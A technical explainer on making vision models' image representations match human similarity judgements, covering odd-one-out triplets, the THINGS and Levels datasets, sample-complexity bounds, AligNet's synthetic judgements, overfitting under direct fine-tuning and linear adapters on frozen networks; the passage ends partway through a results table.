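# Aligning a model's representations with human judgement without overfitting: human data, fine-tuning capacity and synthetic judgements

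## What is a human-aligned representation, and how close do models come without human data?

A neural network for images turns each picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, before it produces an answer. This vector is the network's representation of the picture. ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer (the network design behind most large image models), represents each picture with 768 numbers. The vectors of many pictures form an internal map, on which pictures with similar vectors lie close together. A representation is human-aligned when pictures that people judge more similar lie closer together on this map. If people find a lizard more like a fish than like a fern, the lizard's vector should lie nearer to the fish's than to the fern's.

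Ordinary training does not guarantee human-aligned representations. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) found that a ViT-B trained to classify photographs placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, because the photographs share texture, colour or background. This affects image search, which returns the images nearest to the query. It also affects classifiers built from few examples. A classifier built from a single labelled lizard will label a fern as an animal if the fern lies too close to that lizard.

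The obvious remedy is to train the network on people's judgements of which images belong together. But people can judge only so many images, and a large network can memorise those judgements while its representations of other images stay wrong, or while it loses skills it had before. The practical questions are how much human data the training needs, how much of the network it can safely change, and whether another model could supply the judgements that people have no time to give. In AligNet, the method of Muttenthaler and colleagues, a teacher model fitted to human answers labels ten million further sets of three images.

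### Similarity and the odd-one-out task

The simplest measure of similarity between two vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ is their dot product, $S_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j$, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The AligNet paper scores odd-one-out answers with dot products. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier comparison of many networks, used cosines because they nearly always matched human judgements at least as well as dot products did.

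Measuring similarity in people is harder. A researcher can ask for a rating from 0 to 10, but one person's 6 may be another's 8. The odd-one-out task avoids rating scales. A participant sees three images (a triplet) and picks the one that fits least with the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. Some triplets are easy, such as cat, dog and candelabra, but others, such as knife, table and candelabra, have more than one defensible answer.

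A network can do the same task without being trained on it. In each triplet, the two images with the most similar representations form a pair, and the third is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the human choice. Random guessing gives 33.3%.

Accuracy depends only on which pair comes first. To train a model on the task, or to compare its uncertainty with people's, one needs a probability for each answer. The standard choice is a softmax over the three similarities:

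$$p(\{a,b\} \mid \{i,j,k\}) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab}/\tau)}{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)+\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)+\exp(S_{jk}/\tau)}$$

Here $\{a,b\}$ is the pair in question and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. Suppose the similarities are 2 for lizard and fish, 1 for lizard and fern, and 0 for fish and fern. With $\tau = 1$, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives a probability of about 0.67 that the fern is the odd one out, 0.24 that the fish is, and 0.09 that the lizard is.

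Training minimises the negative log probability that the model gives to the human answer. If the participant picked the fern, the loss in this example is 0.41. If the participant picked the lizard, it is 2.41, and training would push the fish and the fern closer together. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so two models can have the same accuracy but very different confidence. At $\tau = 2$, for example, the same similarities give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

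### The human judgements and their ceilings

Most work in this area uses one set of human similarity judgements, collected with images from THINGS, a database of more than 26,000 photographs of 1,854 kinds of concrete, nameable object. Its makers used one photograph of each object to collect the judgements, and the current release holds 4.7 million odd-one-out responses from 12,340 participants. The 2022 study used an earlier release with 1.46 million responses from 5,301 people.

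The responses cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion triplets that can be formed from 1,854 objects. This is a mild problem, since each object appears in thousands of answered triplets. The number of photographs is a tighter limit, and collecting more responses would not remove it. They would all concern the same 1,854 photographs, and none would compare two photographs of the same kind of object.

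People also disagree, which caps the score that any model can reach. Suppose 25 people answer one triplet and split 15, 7 and 3. A model that always gives the most common answer matches 60% of them, and no other fixed answer does better. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) calculates this cap, called the noise ceiling, for its own set of triplets by taking the share of the most common answer on each triplet and averaging over triplets. The researchers who collected the THINGS judgements estimated a ceiling of 67.22%, give or take 1.04 points, from 25 responses on each of 1,000 random triplets. The AligNet paper uses 66.67%, which is within that margin.

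The usable range on THINGS runs from about 33% to about 67%, so a score of 50% is halfway up. VICE, a statistical model that assigns each object a set of coordinates using only the human answers, gets about 64%, close to the top. It doesn't process images, so it cannot make predictions for a photograph outside the 1,854.

A second limitation of THINGS is that its triplets are random draws, so nearly all of them contain three unrelated objects. The answers therefore contain information about coarse structure, such as how animals relate to vehicles, but little about fine structure, such as how one dog breed relates to another. To test both kinds of structure, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels using ImageNet, a standard collection of well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473 after removing those who stopped early,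 had technical trouble, missed too many trials or failed easy control questions. Five people saw each triplet.

Levels has three kinds of triplet. Coarse-grained triplets show images from three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The researchers drew the images evenly from 717 broader groups, because ImageNet has so many dog and bird classes that a simple random draw would have overrepresented them. Participants found the class-boundary triplets easiest, with a median response time of 2.04 seconds, compared with 3.07 for fine-grained and 3.25 for coarse-grained triplets.

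Levels calculated its human benchmark differently from THINGS. For each triplet, it held out each of the five people in turn and checked whether that person agreed with the majority of the other four. Average agreement was 61.92% on coarse-grained, 65.92% on fine-grained and 89.21% on class-boundary triplets. Levels scored models, however, against the majority answer of the whole group. If four people choose the fern and one chooses the fish, each of the four agrees with the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so human agreement is 80%, but a model that chooses the fern scores 100%. A model can therefore score above the human figure by predicting the typical answer more reliably than individual people do. The human figures measure how much people agree and are not an upper limit on a model's score.

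For some older datasets, people dragged similar pictures close together on a screen instead of judging triplets. This gives a table of similarities for every pair of pictures. Researchers build the same table from a model's representations and compute the rank correlation between the two tables. A value of 1 means both tables rank the pairs in the same order of similarity, and 0 means the rankings have no relation.

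### What can go wrong in training

Overfitting means fitting the training items in a way that does not carry over to new ones. For similarity judgements, a new triplet of familiar photographs is a weak test, because a model can pass it by storing a good position for each photograph. VICE passes this test even though it cannot place a new photograph at all. A stronger test uses objects that appeared in no training triplet. ViT-B has roughly 86 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to place 1,854 photographs correctly one by one without learning anything general about the kinds of object they show.

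Forgetting is the loss of abilities from earlier training. A pretrained network's representation contains much information that people's odd-one-out answers don't, such as the difference between two warbler species. Training on coarse judgements doesn't reward the network for keeping such distinctions, and may move all birds so close together in the representation that the network can no longer distinguish the warblers.

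Capacity here means which parameters fine-tuning may change and by how much. It ranges from training a single matrix on the output of a frozen network to training every parameter. More capacity allows a better fit to human answers but also increases the risk of overfitting and forgetting. These two risks need separate checks, since a model can do well on new objects and still have lost its ability to tell warblers apart.

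### Models before any human data

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a wide range of pretrained vision models on THINGS and found almost no relation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with human odd-one-out judgements (r = 0.099). On a reference set of triplets whose correct answers came from category labels, accuracy did rise with ImageNet performance, so the weak relation was specific to human answers and not a result of the odd-one-out format.

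The study then varied one factor at a time. Networks of the same design (ResNet-50) trained with different objectives differed substantially in human alignment. Networks of different designs trained with the same objective were about equally aligned, even though some classified ImageNet much better than others. Parameter count showed no relation to alignment. Among networks that learn from unlabelled images, those that pull matching images together and also push non-matching ones apart were better aligned than those that only pull, but they classified ImageNet less well. Results were broadly the same on two older datasets in which people arranged pictures on a screen.

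Training data also affected how well models agreed with people. Models trained on images with captions, or on a very large labelled collection, did better than models trained on ImageNet alone, though the difference was clearer after a linear transformation than in the raw representations. The advantage varied by topic, and the image-and-text models were among the worst on triplets where the judgement depends on vehicles. The paper concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to produce human-like representations.

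The AligNet paper (Muttenthaler and colleagues) reports odd-one-out accuracies, in percent, for a later set of models before any alignment. The three supervised ViTs are one design in three sizes, trained to classify ImageNet images. The DINO models learned from images without labels, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and CapPa learned to write captions.

| Model | THINGS | Levels, coarse | Levels, fine | Levels, class-boundary |
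|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 39.28 | 40.08 | 51.30 | 92.23 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 34.92 | 36.10 | 46.04 | 88.73 |
| ViT-L (supervised) | 34.84 | 35.45 | 40.75 | 93.67 |
| CapPa ViT-B | 40.58 | 42.99 | 49.36 | 70.37 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 46.75 | 52.44 | 62.92 | 90.09 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.24 | 57.38 | 57.72 | 89.74 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20 | 46.88 | 53.44 | 81.96 |
| SigLIP So400m | 44.24 | 50.24 | 57.27 | 90.42 |
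| *Human benchmark* | *66.67* | *61.92* | *65.92* | *89.21* |

The supervised ViT-B scores 34.92% on THINGS, less than two points above guessing. DINOv2, the best of the group, reaches 51.24%, a little over half the distance from guessing to the ceiling. ViT-L has the highest score in the table on class-boundary triplets but the lowest on coarse-grained ones. It separates lizards from ferns almost perfectly, but the way it arranges broad categories is barely human-like. This is probably because classification training penalises a network for confusing two classes but not for where it places the classes relative to one another. Size does not help here either, since the smallest of the three supervised models agrees best with people on THINGS.

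The arrangement data show a similar pattern. On one set of 118 images, the rank correlation with human judgements was 0.041 for ViT-L and 0.492 for DINOv2. The raw models' uncertainty also matched human uncertainty poorly. People take longer on triplets they disagree about, so response time is a rough measure of their uncertainty. On coarse-grained triplets, its correlation with model uncertainty was between −0.014 and 0.184.

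Part of the shortfall in these scores may come from the use of dot products, which the 2022 study found to be a slightly weaker measure. The shortfall is also smaller in the fine-grained column. DINOv1 is within three points of person-to-person agreement there before any alignment, so careless training on coarse judgements could make it worse.

### What newer comparisons add

The 2026 studies mostly confirm that models are weakest at matching the coarse structure of human judgements. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested six vision transformers, including SigLIP and the newer DINOv3, and found that they generally aligned less well with coarse human judgements than with fine ones. Across the six models, coarse alignment on THINGS correlated with how well people could predict where a model's internal features respond in a new image (ρ = 0.84),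 while fine alignment did not. Six models are a small sample for a correlation, but the result is a reason to care about coarse structure beyond image search.

Models also agree only partly with people on other tests. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, an unaligned SigLIP model scored 47.1% on triplets shown with additional images as context. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) collected similarity comparisons from 115 people and found only partial alignment in 12 widely used embedding models of the kind used in search and recommendation. General-purpose chat models have the same problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Levels and found that they matched or slightly outperformed the better raw vision models.

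*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports that agreement with people rises with model size in most model families, contrary to the 2022 finding on size. It uses odd-one-out triplets in which a text prompt specifies the sense of similarity. The triplets come from the same distribution as the training data for the study's own similarity measure, so the trend may hold for fine-tuned models but not for raw ones. Larger models can be expected to learn a task better once they have training data for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.0% on these triplets with all three images in view, but this score is not comparable to the THINGS ceiling because the triplets differ.

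A model can also be good at a visual task without being human-like at it. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared 45 models with human observers on identical trials, and 34 were more accurate than the people. Only four, all closed commercial models, shared errors with people as much as people shared errors with each other. The ranking also depended on the kind of similarity. DINOv2 was the best image encoder on colour but middling on semantic odd-one-out triplets, where CLIP, an image-and-text model, came first. The AligNet table shows the opposite order, with DINOv2 ahead of the image-and-text models, so it seems unwise to name a single most human-aligned raw model.

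*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) broke down the similarity structure of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and checked how often each dimension recurs in other models. Models with more shared dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). People could usually name what a shared dimension represented, often a category such as animals or food, but found most model-specific dimensions uninterpretable. Neither parameter count nor ImageNet accuracy explained which models had more shared dimensions. This fits the 2022 result on size but doesn't explain what produces the shared dimensions.

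Changing the training objective remains the most promising way to improve alignment. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) held architecture, scale and data fixed and varied only the balance between learning to classify images and learning what images look like in general. On all six human benchmarks, the best model fell between the two extremes. None of the six uses THINGS judgements, so the study supports the claim that objectives matter but doesn't show how to fix the order among broad categories.

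A much simpler change does fix a good part of it. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 class labels with as few as eight. To make the eight classes, they took the representations of a pretrained model such as CLIP, found the three directions along which the images vary most, and split the images in two at the median of each. The resulting network, a small 2012-style design, matched the human similarity structure in THINGS better than every pretrained model they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. It beat an identical network trained on the 1,000 classes for 82% of the 1,854 objects. Networks trained on coarse labels for 10,000 images still beat the 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

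The finding is hard to reconcile with an explanation in the AligNet paper. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared ImageNet models with models trained on Ecoset, a collection of similar size with 565 classes, and attributed the Ecoset models' poorer alignment to the smaller number of classes. But their own scores are mixed. Across four network designs and three levels, Ecoset models score higher in six of twelve comparisons, including three of the four on coarse-grained triplets. Mehta and Bonner's experiment is better controlled, since only the labels change, and it suggests instead that fewer classes can be better for coarse structure.

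How far this counts as alignment without human data is debatable. The training used no similarity judgements, but CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and the researchers used human judgements on 370 of the objects to choose which layer of each network to score on the rest. They also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor). On human similarity, these did slightly worse than the CLIP-derived classes but still better than the 1,000-class labels. Splits based on raw pixel values did not work, so the groups have to be meaningful.

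The measure also favours the method, because a rank correlation over all pairs of 1,854 different objects depends mostly on getting the broad categories right. Training a network to tell eight groups apart does little to keep dog breeds distinct. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that fine-grained recognition needs learning beyond a handful of broad classes, and suggest teaching the coarse distinctions first and the finer ones afterwards.

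## Why does a large model overfit when it is trained directly on millions of human judgements?

In the supplement to the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B directly on human odd-one-out responses from THINGS. Nearly all of the resulting models were worse than the original model at learning ImageNet classes from one example each, and all of them matched human answers less well than models trained on synthetic judgements. This happened even though the current THINGS release holds 4.7 million responses, and ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million labelled photographs are enough to train a ViT-B from scratch.

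### What 4.7 million answers contain

Under the softmax model, the answer to a triplet depends only on the similarities of its three pairs. The 1,854 photographs form 1,854 × 1,853 / 2 = 1,717,731 pairs, so the answers to all 1.06 billion possible triplets depend on one table of 1.72 million similarities. Each answer involves three pairs, so 4.7 million answers cover each pair about eight times on average. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) converts the 4.7 million answers into such a table, fits a model with a limited number of dimensions to it, and predicts held-out answers from the fitted similarities.

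The reduction assumes that the similarity of two objects does not depend on the third object in the triplet. People's answers shift somewhat with context, but models that leave this out still come close to the noise ceiling.

More answers make the entries in this table more precise, but they don't add entries for new photographs. To place a new photograph, a model must learn to compute its position from its pixels, and THINGS provides only 1,854 examples to learn from.

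The same data can therefore be enough to fit a small model but too little to train a large one. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, fitted the 4.7 million responses with a model that gives each photograph 66 coordinates. There are 122,364 coordinates in total and about 38 responses for each, so the data determine the positions of the photographs quite well. A ViT-B that learns to reproduce those positions has more than 46,000 parameters for every photograph.

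The responses also contain little information relative to the number of parameters. A choice between three options carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so all the responses together carry at most 7.4 million bits, which is less than a megabyte and less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. Disagreement between people lowers the figure further. If, on every triplet, 67% of people choose one answer and the rest split evenly between the other two, a single response carries only about 0.34 bits about what people in general would choose.

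The ratio of bits to parameters cannot explain overfitting by itself, though. An ImageNet label is a choice among 1,000 classes and carries at most 10 bits, so all the labels together carry at most 12.8 million bits. That is less than twice the THINGS total and far less than one bit per parameter, yet a ViT-B trained on ImageNet classifies new photographs well. The two datasets differ much more in their number of photographs, since ImageNet has about 690 times as many as THINGS.

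### How many comparisons it takes to place known items

Statisticians have studied the easier part of the problem, which they call ordinal embedding. The task is to place $n$ items in a $d$-dimensional space using only comparisons of the form "item $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$". An odd-one-out answer gives two such comparisons. If someone picks the fern as the odd one out from a lizard, a fish and a fern, then the lizard is closer to the fish than to the fern, and the fish is closer to the lizard than to the fern.

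Jamieson and Nowak showed in 2011 that exact placement takes at least $C n \log n$ comparisons, where $C$ depends only on $d$ (summarised in *Some theory for ordinal embedding*, 2015). Their proof counts the possible arrangements of the items, which is easiest to see when the items lie on a line. Comparisons then determine which of any three items lies between the other two, and so fix the order of all the items up to reversal. There are $n!/2$ such orders, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain possible, so at least $\log_2(n!/2)$ comparisons are necessary, or about 17,500 for 1,854 items. In more dimensions there are more possible arrangements, and the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

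With 66 dimensions and 1,854 photographs, $d\,n\log_2 n$ is about 1.3 million. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the constant is unknown and the argument assumes answers without errors. Even so, the number of judgements in THINGS is in the right range for a map with 66 dimensions.

There are too few responses for a map with 768 dimensions, the number a ViT-B has. The same formula gives a requirement of about 15.5 million responses for such a map, more than three times the number available. Placing 1,854 photographs freely in 768 dimensions means setting 1.42 million coordinates, with little more than three responses per coordinate. If nothing restricts the network to a simpler map, the responses may not determine even the positions of the photographs that people judged.

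Lower bounds show when data are certainly too few. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, asked when noisy comparisons are enough. They assumed random triplets and found that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat G) - R(G^*) \;\le\; 8L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{18\,d\,n\log n}{|S|}} \;+\; L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{288\log(2/\delta)}{|S|}}$$

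Here $R$ is the expected loss on a random triplet, $\hat G$ is the fitted map, $G^*$ is the true one and $|S|$ is the number of comparisons. $L$ measures how steeply the loss can change, and $\gamma$ limits how far the items can lie from the centre. The first fraction is the important part because it means the number of comparisons has to grow like $d\,n\log n$ to keep the error constant, the same rate as in the lower bound.

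The formula shows how the number of comparisons required grows, but its constants make it useless for estimating that number. With $L\gamma = 1$, 66 dimensions and 4.7 million comparisons, the first term is about 15, while guessing on a two-way comparison has a logistic loss of only 0.69. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take around 106 billion comparisons, a hundred times the number of distinct THINGS triplets.

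A bound written for odd-one-out data gets closer to realistic numbers. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, derived it for the model of the same name. They round each object's coordinates to a few allowed values, so that the number of possible maps is very large but finite. For any single map, a standard inequality limits how far its error on the training triplets can stray from its error on all triplets. Adding up the failure probabilities over every possible map gives a guarantee that covers whichever map the training picks. The required number of answers is

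$$n_{\text{answers}} \;\ge\; \frac{m\,d\,\log(k+1) + \log(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

for $m$ objects, $d$ dimensions, $k+1$ allowed values per coordinate and a tolerated gap of $\epsilon$ between training error and true error. The paper suggests five allowed values, a gap of 10 percentage points and a failure probability of 0.001. For 1,854 objects and the 45 dimensions of its representative THINGS model, this comes to 6.7 million answers. With 4.7 million, the guaranteed gap is about 12 points. A gap of that size would be large on a scale that runs from 33% to 67%, but real models do much better than the worst case.

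Recovering the true positions is harder than predicting answers, at least in theory. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (2023) cites a result by Ghosh and colleagues that $O(d^8 n\log n)$ noisy triplets are enough if the researcher chooses each one based on earlier answers. At 66 dimensions, $d^8$ alone is about 360 trillion.

### Bounds for a rule that covers new items

The results so far concern items that have no description apart from their place in the comparisons. Metric learning starts instead from features, such as the vector that a frozen network computes for each photograph, and learns how to weigh them. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, studied squared distances of the form

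$$d_K(x_i,x_j) = (x_i-x_j)^\top K\,(x_i-x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is a vector of $p$ features and $K$ is a $p \times p$ matrix to be learned from comparisons. Once training has fixed $K$, the formula gives a distance for any two photographs whose features the network can compute, including new ones.

If $K$ has rank $d$, meaning that it uses only $d$ combinations of the features, it has roughly $d \times p$ free numbers. The required number of comparisons is about proportional to $d \times p$, apart from logarithmic factors, and grows only logarithmically with the number of items. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. For the 768 features of a ViT-B and a rank of 66, $d \times p$ is 50,688, so by this count the 4.7 million judgements in THINGS are plenty, at more than 90 per free number.

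But the 2017 theorem limits the error only on new triplets of the same photographs, not on new photographs, because Jain and colleagues drew their random triplets from a fixed set of known items. The simple $d \times p$ rate also assumes that features spread evenly in all directions, and its derivation uses more than $p\log p$ items, which would be about 5,100 photographs for a ViT-B. Having only 1,854 photographs doesn't prove that the rate fails, because the condition on the number of items is sufficient but may not be necessary. The assumption that features spread evenly is the more doubtful of the two for a trained network.

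*Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) replaces the fixed set with items drawn independently from an unknown distribution for every triplet, and its guarantee covers new draws from that distribution. Such a guarantee would be useful for new photographs, but THINGS doesn't meet its conditions because its triplets reuse the same photographs. The 1,854 photographs provide only 618 triplets with no photograph in common. Triplets that reuse photographs still add information, so 618 is a pessimistic estimate of the effective sample size, but for new photographs it is probably a better starting point than 4.7 million.

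The theorems have two further limitations when applied to training a network. First, they measure average error over random triplets. On THINGS, a map could scramble the dog breeds while barely increasing this average error. Second, the metric-learning bounds assume fixed features. Full fine-tuning changes the features, and neither $d \times p$ nor the number of dimensions describes how much freedom the network then has.

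### What happens as the number of judgements grows

Measured accuracy levels off with far less data than the worst-case bounds suggest. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) introduced SPoSE in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. The model gives each object a list of non-negative coordinates, most of them close to zero. They fitted it to 1,450,119 responses, about 0.14% of the possible triplets. It predicted 63.7% of answers on new triplets, nearly 90% of the way from guessing to the estimated ceiling of 67.3%.

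They also tested whether SPoSE could relate objects that had never appeared together in its training data. They chose 48 objects from 48 different categories, removed every training triplet that contained two or more of them, and refitted the model. It predicted 59.2% of the answers on triplets containing only these objects, while the best vectors derived from text reached 42.5%. Its predicted similarities for pairs of the 48 objects correlated at 0.90 with the human ones. SPoSE could do this because each object still appeared in a couple of thousand training triplets with other objects, which determined its coordinates.

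With few answers, the result depends heavily on what the model assumes in advance. In the VICE experiments, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained VICE and SPoSE on 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a training set of about 1.5 million answers. At 5%, or roughly 75,000 answers, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing. It had to set about 91,000 coordinates (49 for each of 1,854 objects), which is more than the number of answers. At 10%, its accuracy varied widely with the random starting point and the part of the data used. VICE did much better than guessing at both sizes and varied little. It assumes that each coordinate is either close to zero or free to take a larger value, which fits the THINGS data better than SPoSE's assumption does. On the full set, the two models did equally well.

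This comparison matters for large networks because it separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the model's flexibility. Both models were trained on the same answers about the same objects, and only one of them failed. A suitable restriction on the model can replace many extra judgements.

When a dataset already contains more than a million judgements, adding more seems to improve accuracy little. Hebart and colleagues compared a SPoSE model based on 1.46 million responses with one based on the full 4.7 million, of which they used 4.1 million for training. Overall accuracy was 64.60% for the smaller set and 64.13% for the larger one, with re-estimated noise ceilings between 67.7% and 68.9%.

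The additional responses did add detail. The number of dimensions rose from 49 to 66, almost exactly as the researchers had predicted from subsets of the first data set. Some new dimensions separated properties that had been mixed together, such as plant-related and green, and others were narrower, such as dessert in place of food. The larger model also predicted similarities within a category better, a kind of gain that barely changes average accuracy on random triplets. Hebart and colleagues estimated that the number of dimensions would level off at about 67.5 and concluded that still more responses might not justify their cost.

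People seem to differ from one another in fairly stable ways, so much of the remaining disagreement isn't random error. When the same person saw the same triplet again after 16 to 20 other triplets, the two answers agreed 86.3% of the time. Memory of the first answer probably raises this figure, but it is far above the ceiling of about 68% for answers pooled across people. A single shared map cannot represent the differences between people, however many responses it is fitted to.

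Accuracy also comes close to the ceiling for words. Trained on about 800,000 responses to 2,372 adjectives, VICE predicted 55.9% of answers against a ceiling of 60.7%, using only 21 dimensions. With so few dimensions, a modest number of answers per item is enough to place a fixed list of words or pictures along them.

### Fine-tuning directly on THINGS

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained AligNet's student models on ten million synthetic triplets from ImageNet. They found that cutting the number of triplets by up to two orders of magnitude preserved most of the improvement in one-shot classification, in which a simple classifier learns each class from a single labelled image. If about 100,000 synthetic triplets are nearly enough, then 4.7 million human triplets should be more than enough, and the teacher model might be unnecessary. In the AligNet supplement, they tested this possibility by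 training directly on human judgements.

They therefore fine-tuned two models of ViT-B size, DINOv1 and SigLIP, on the human THINGS answers, using many combinations of learning rate, weight decay and other settings. They measured each resulting model's one-shot accuracy on ImageNet and odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS.

One-shot accuracy after direct training was consistently lower than after AligNet training, and almost always lower than before any fine-tuning. On THINGS, none of the settings matched the AligNet version of the same model, which reached 60.56% for DINOv1 and 62.54% for SigLIP. The THINGS result is more surprising because the directly trained models had learned from the judgements on which the test is based, while the AligNet students had learned from a teacher's answers about ImageNet photographs.

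Strong $\ell_2$ regularisation did not prevent the overfitting. In AligNet's own fine-tuning, this regularisation is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current parameters and their pretrained values, and the direct runs presumably used the same one. The penalty limits how far the parameters move overall, but it doesn't distinguish a change that captures a general rule from one that fits a particular photograph.

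The small number of photographs in THINGS may not explain the whole failure. In the same set of checks, cutting the ImageNet photographs behind the synthetic triplets from 1.28 million to around 13,000 also preserved most of the one-shot improvement. That is still seven times as many photographs as in THINGS, so a sharp decline could begin below it. But if only the variety of images mattered, one would expect a clearer loss from such a large cut. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest two other differences that may contribute. Unlike THINGS, which selects triplets at random and records one person's choice for each, AligNet selects them using clusters of similar images and trains on soft labels.

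### Overfitting or forgetting?

The AligNet paper calls the result overfitting, but the two measurements test different things. Direct training could have failed in at least three ways, and each would produce a different pattern of scores.

| What goes wrong | New triplets of the same photographs | Human similarity of new photographs | Earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits the accidents of individual answers | low | low | may fall |
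| The model memorises where each photograph belongs | high | low | may fall |
| The model forgets | can stay high | can stay high | fall |

The drop in one-shot ImageNet accuracy counts as forgetting, the last column, but we can't tell from the score what caused it. The coarse THINGS answers may have pulled related ImageNet classes together, as in the warbler example. Or the changes that moved 1,854 photographs into place may have displaced many other images more or less at random, in which case the forgetting would be a side effect of memorising photographs.

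If the direct runs used the standard THINGS test, memorising the photographs does not explain their low accuracy. That test uses new triplets of the same 1,854 photographs, so memorising them would have helped. A network that stored the right position for each photograph would score about 64%, as VICE does, which is higher than both AligNet students and the directly trained models.

A more likely explanation is that the model fits the noise in individual answers. The THINGS training data contain only one response per triplet, and about a third of responses differ from the answer that most people would give. VICE and SPoSE average out this noise because they have few effective dimensions. A ViT-B, with 768 dimensions and about three answers per coordinate, can fit much more of it. Training on the single chosen answer also encourages this, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes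 more confident in that answer, even where people are evenly split.

Underfitting could also explain the low score. With a very low learning rate or a very strong penalty, DINOv1 would stay near its original 46.75%. Training accuracy would distinguish the two explanations, because an overfitted model does better on its training triplets than an underfitted one, but Muttenthaler and colleagues don't report it for these runs. They tried many settings, and it would be surprising if all of them caused underfitting, so overfitting is the more likely explanation, although the experiment doesn't establish it.

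The middle column of the table is empty for these runs because Muttenthaler and colleagues give no scores for the directly trained models on human judgements of new photographs, such as those in Levels. The shortage of photographs should hurt performance most on those judgements, so these runs don't test the strongest prediction from the count of images. The runs also cover only one size of network, so they don't show whether a larger one would overfit more.

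They do show that a penalty on parameter changes is not enough to prevent overfitting when fine-tuning the whole network on 1,854 photographs. A stricter option is to freeze the network and train one matrix on its output. A matrix acting on 768 features can send at most 768 photographs to arbitrary positions, fewer than half of those in THINGS. To fit the rest, it has to use features that many photographs share.

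## How far does a linear adapter on a frozen model get?

A linear adapter is a trained matrix that multiplies the output of a network whose parameters stay fixed. On the best frozen models, it raises agreement with human answers on THINGS to between 60% and 62%, against a ceiling of about 67%, for objects that were not in its training data. But with the wrong penalty, the adapter destroys much of the fine structure, and some frozen models improve far less than others.

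### Reweighting features to match ratings

The approach goes back to Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*. They used 120 photographs of animals, which form 7,140 pairs, and had ten people rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. They compared the average ratings with the representations of VGG, an image classifier whose last hidden layer gives 4,096 numbers per photograph. Dot products of the raw representations explained 43% of the variance in the ratings. The researchers then gave each feature a weight:

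$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for photograph $i$. A larger weight makes a feature count more, and a weight of zero removes it. This adapter is about the most restricted possible, because it cannot mix features. Finding the weights is ordinary linear regression, with the products $f_{ik}f_{jk}$ as predictors.

With 4,096 weights and only 7,140 average ratings, an unrestricted regression would still overfit. Peterson and colleagues used ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$ to the squared error and so favours small weights. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, dividing the pairs into six parts, fitting on five and testing on the sixth. The weighted features explained 84% of the variance in held-out pairs, compared with 91% when the researchers fitted the weights to all the pairs. When they gave each photograph the features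 of a different one and repeated the procedure, the weighted features explained less than 1% of the variance, so the large number of weights could not have produced the result alone.

Reweighting the features also lowered a classifier's score from 0.94 to 0.89 on a separate set of 1,740 photographs from 19 animal classes. This is a small case of forgetting, even though the network itself had not changed.

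Holding out pairs is also a lenient test, because each photograph in a held-out pair appears in about a hundred training pairs, so the weights may suit those particular photographs. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) extended the experiment to six sets of 120 photographs and added a stricter version, in which no photograph appeared in both training and test pairs. The table gives the share of variance explained by VGG.

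| Photographs | Raw features | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
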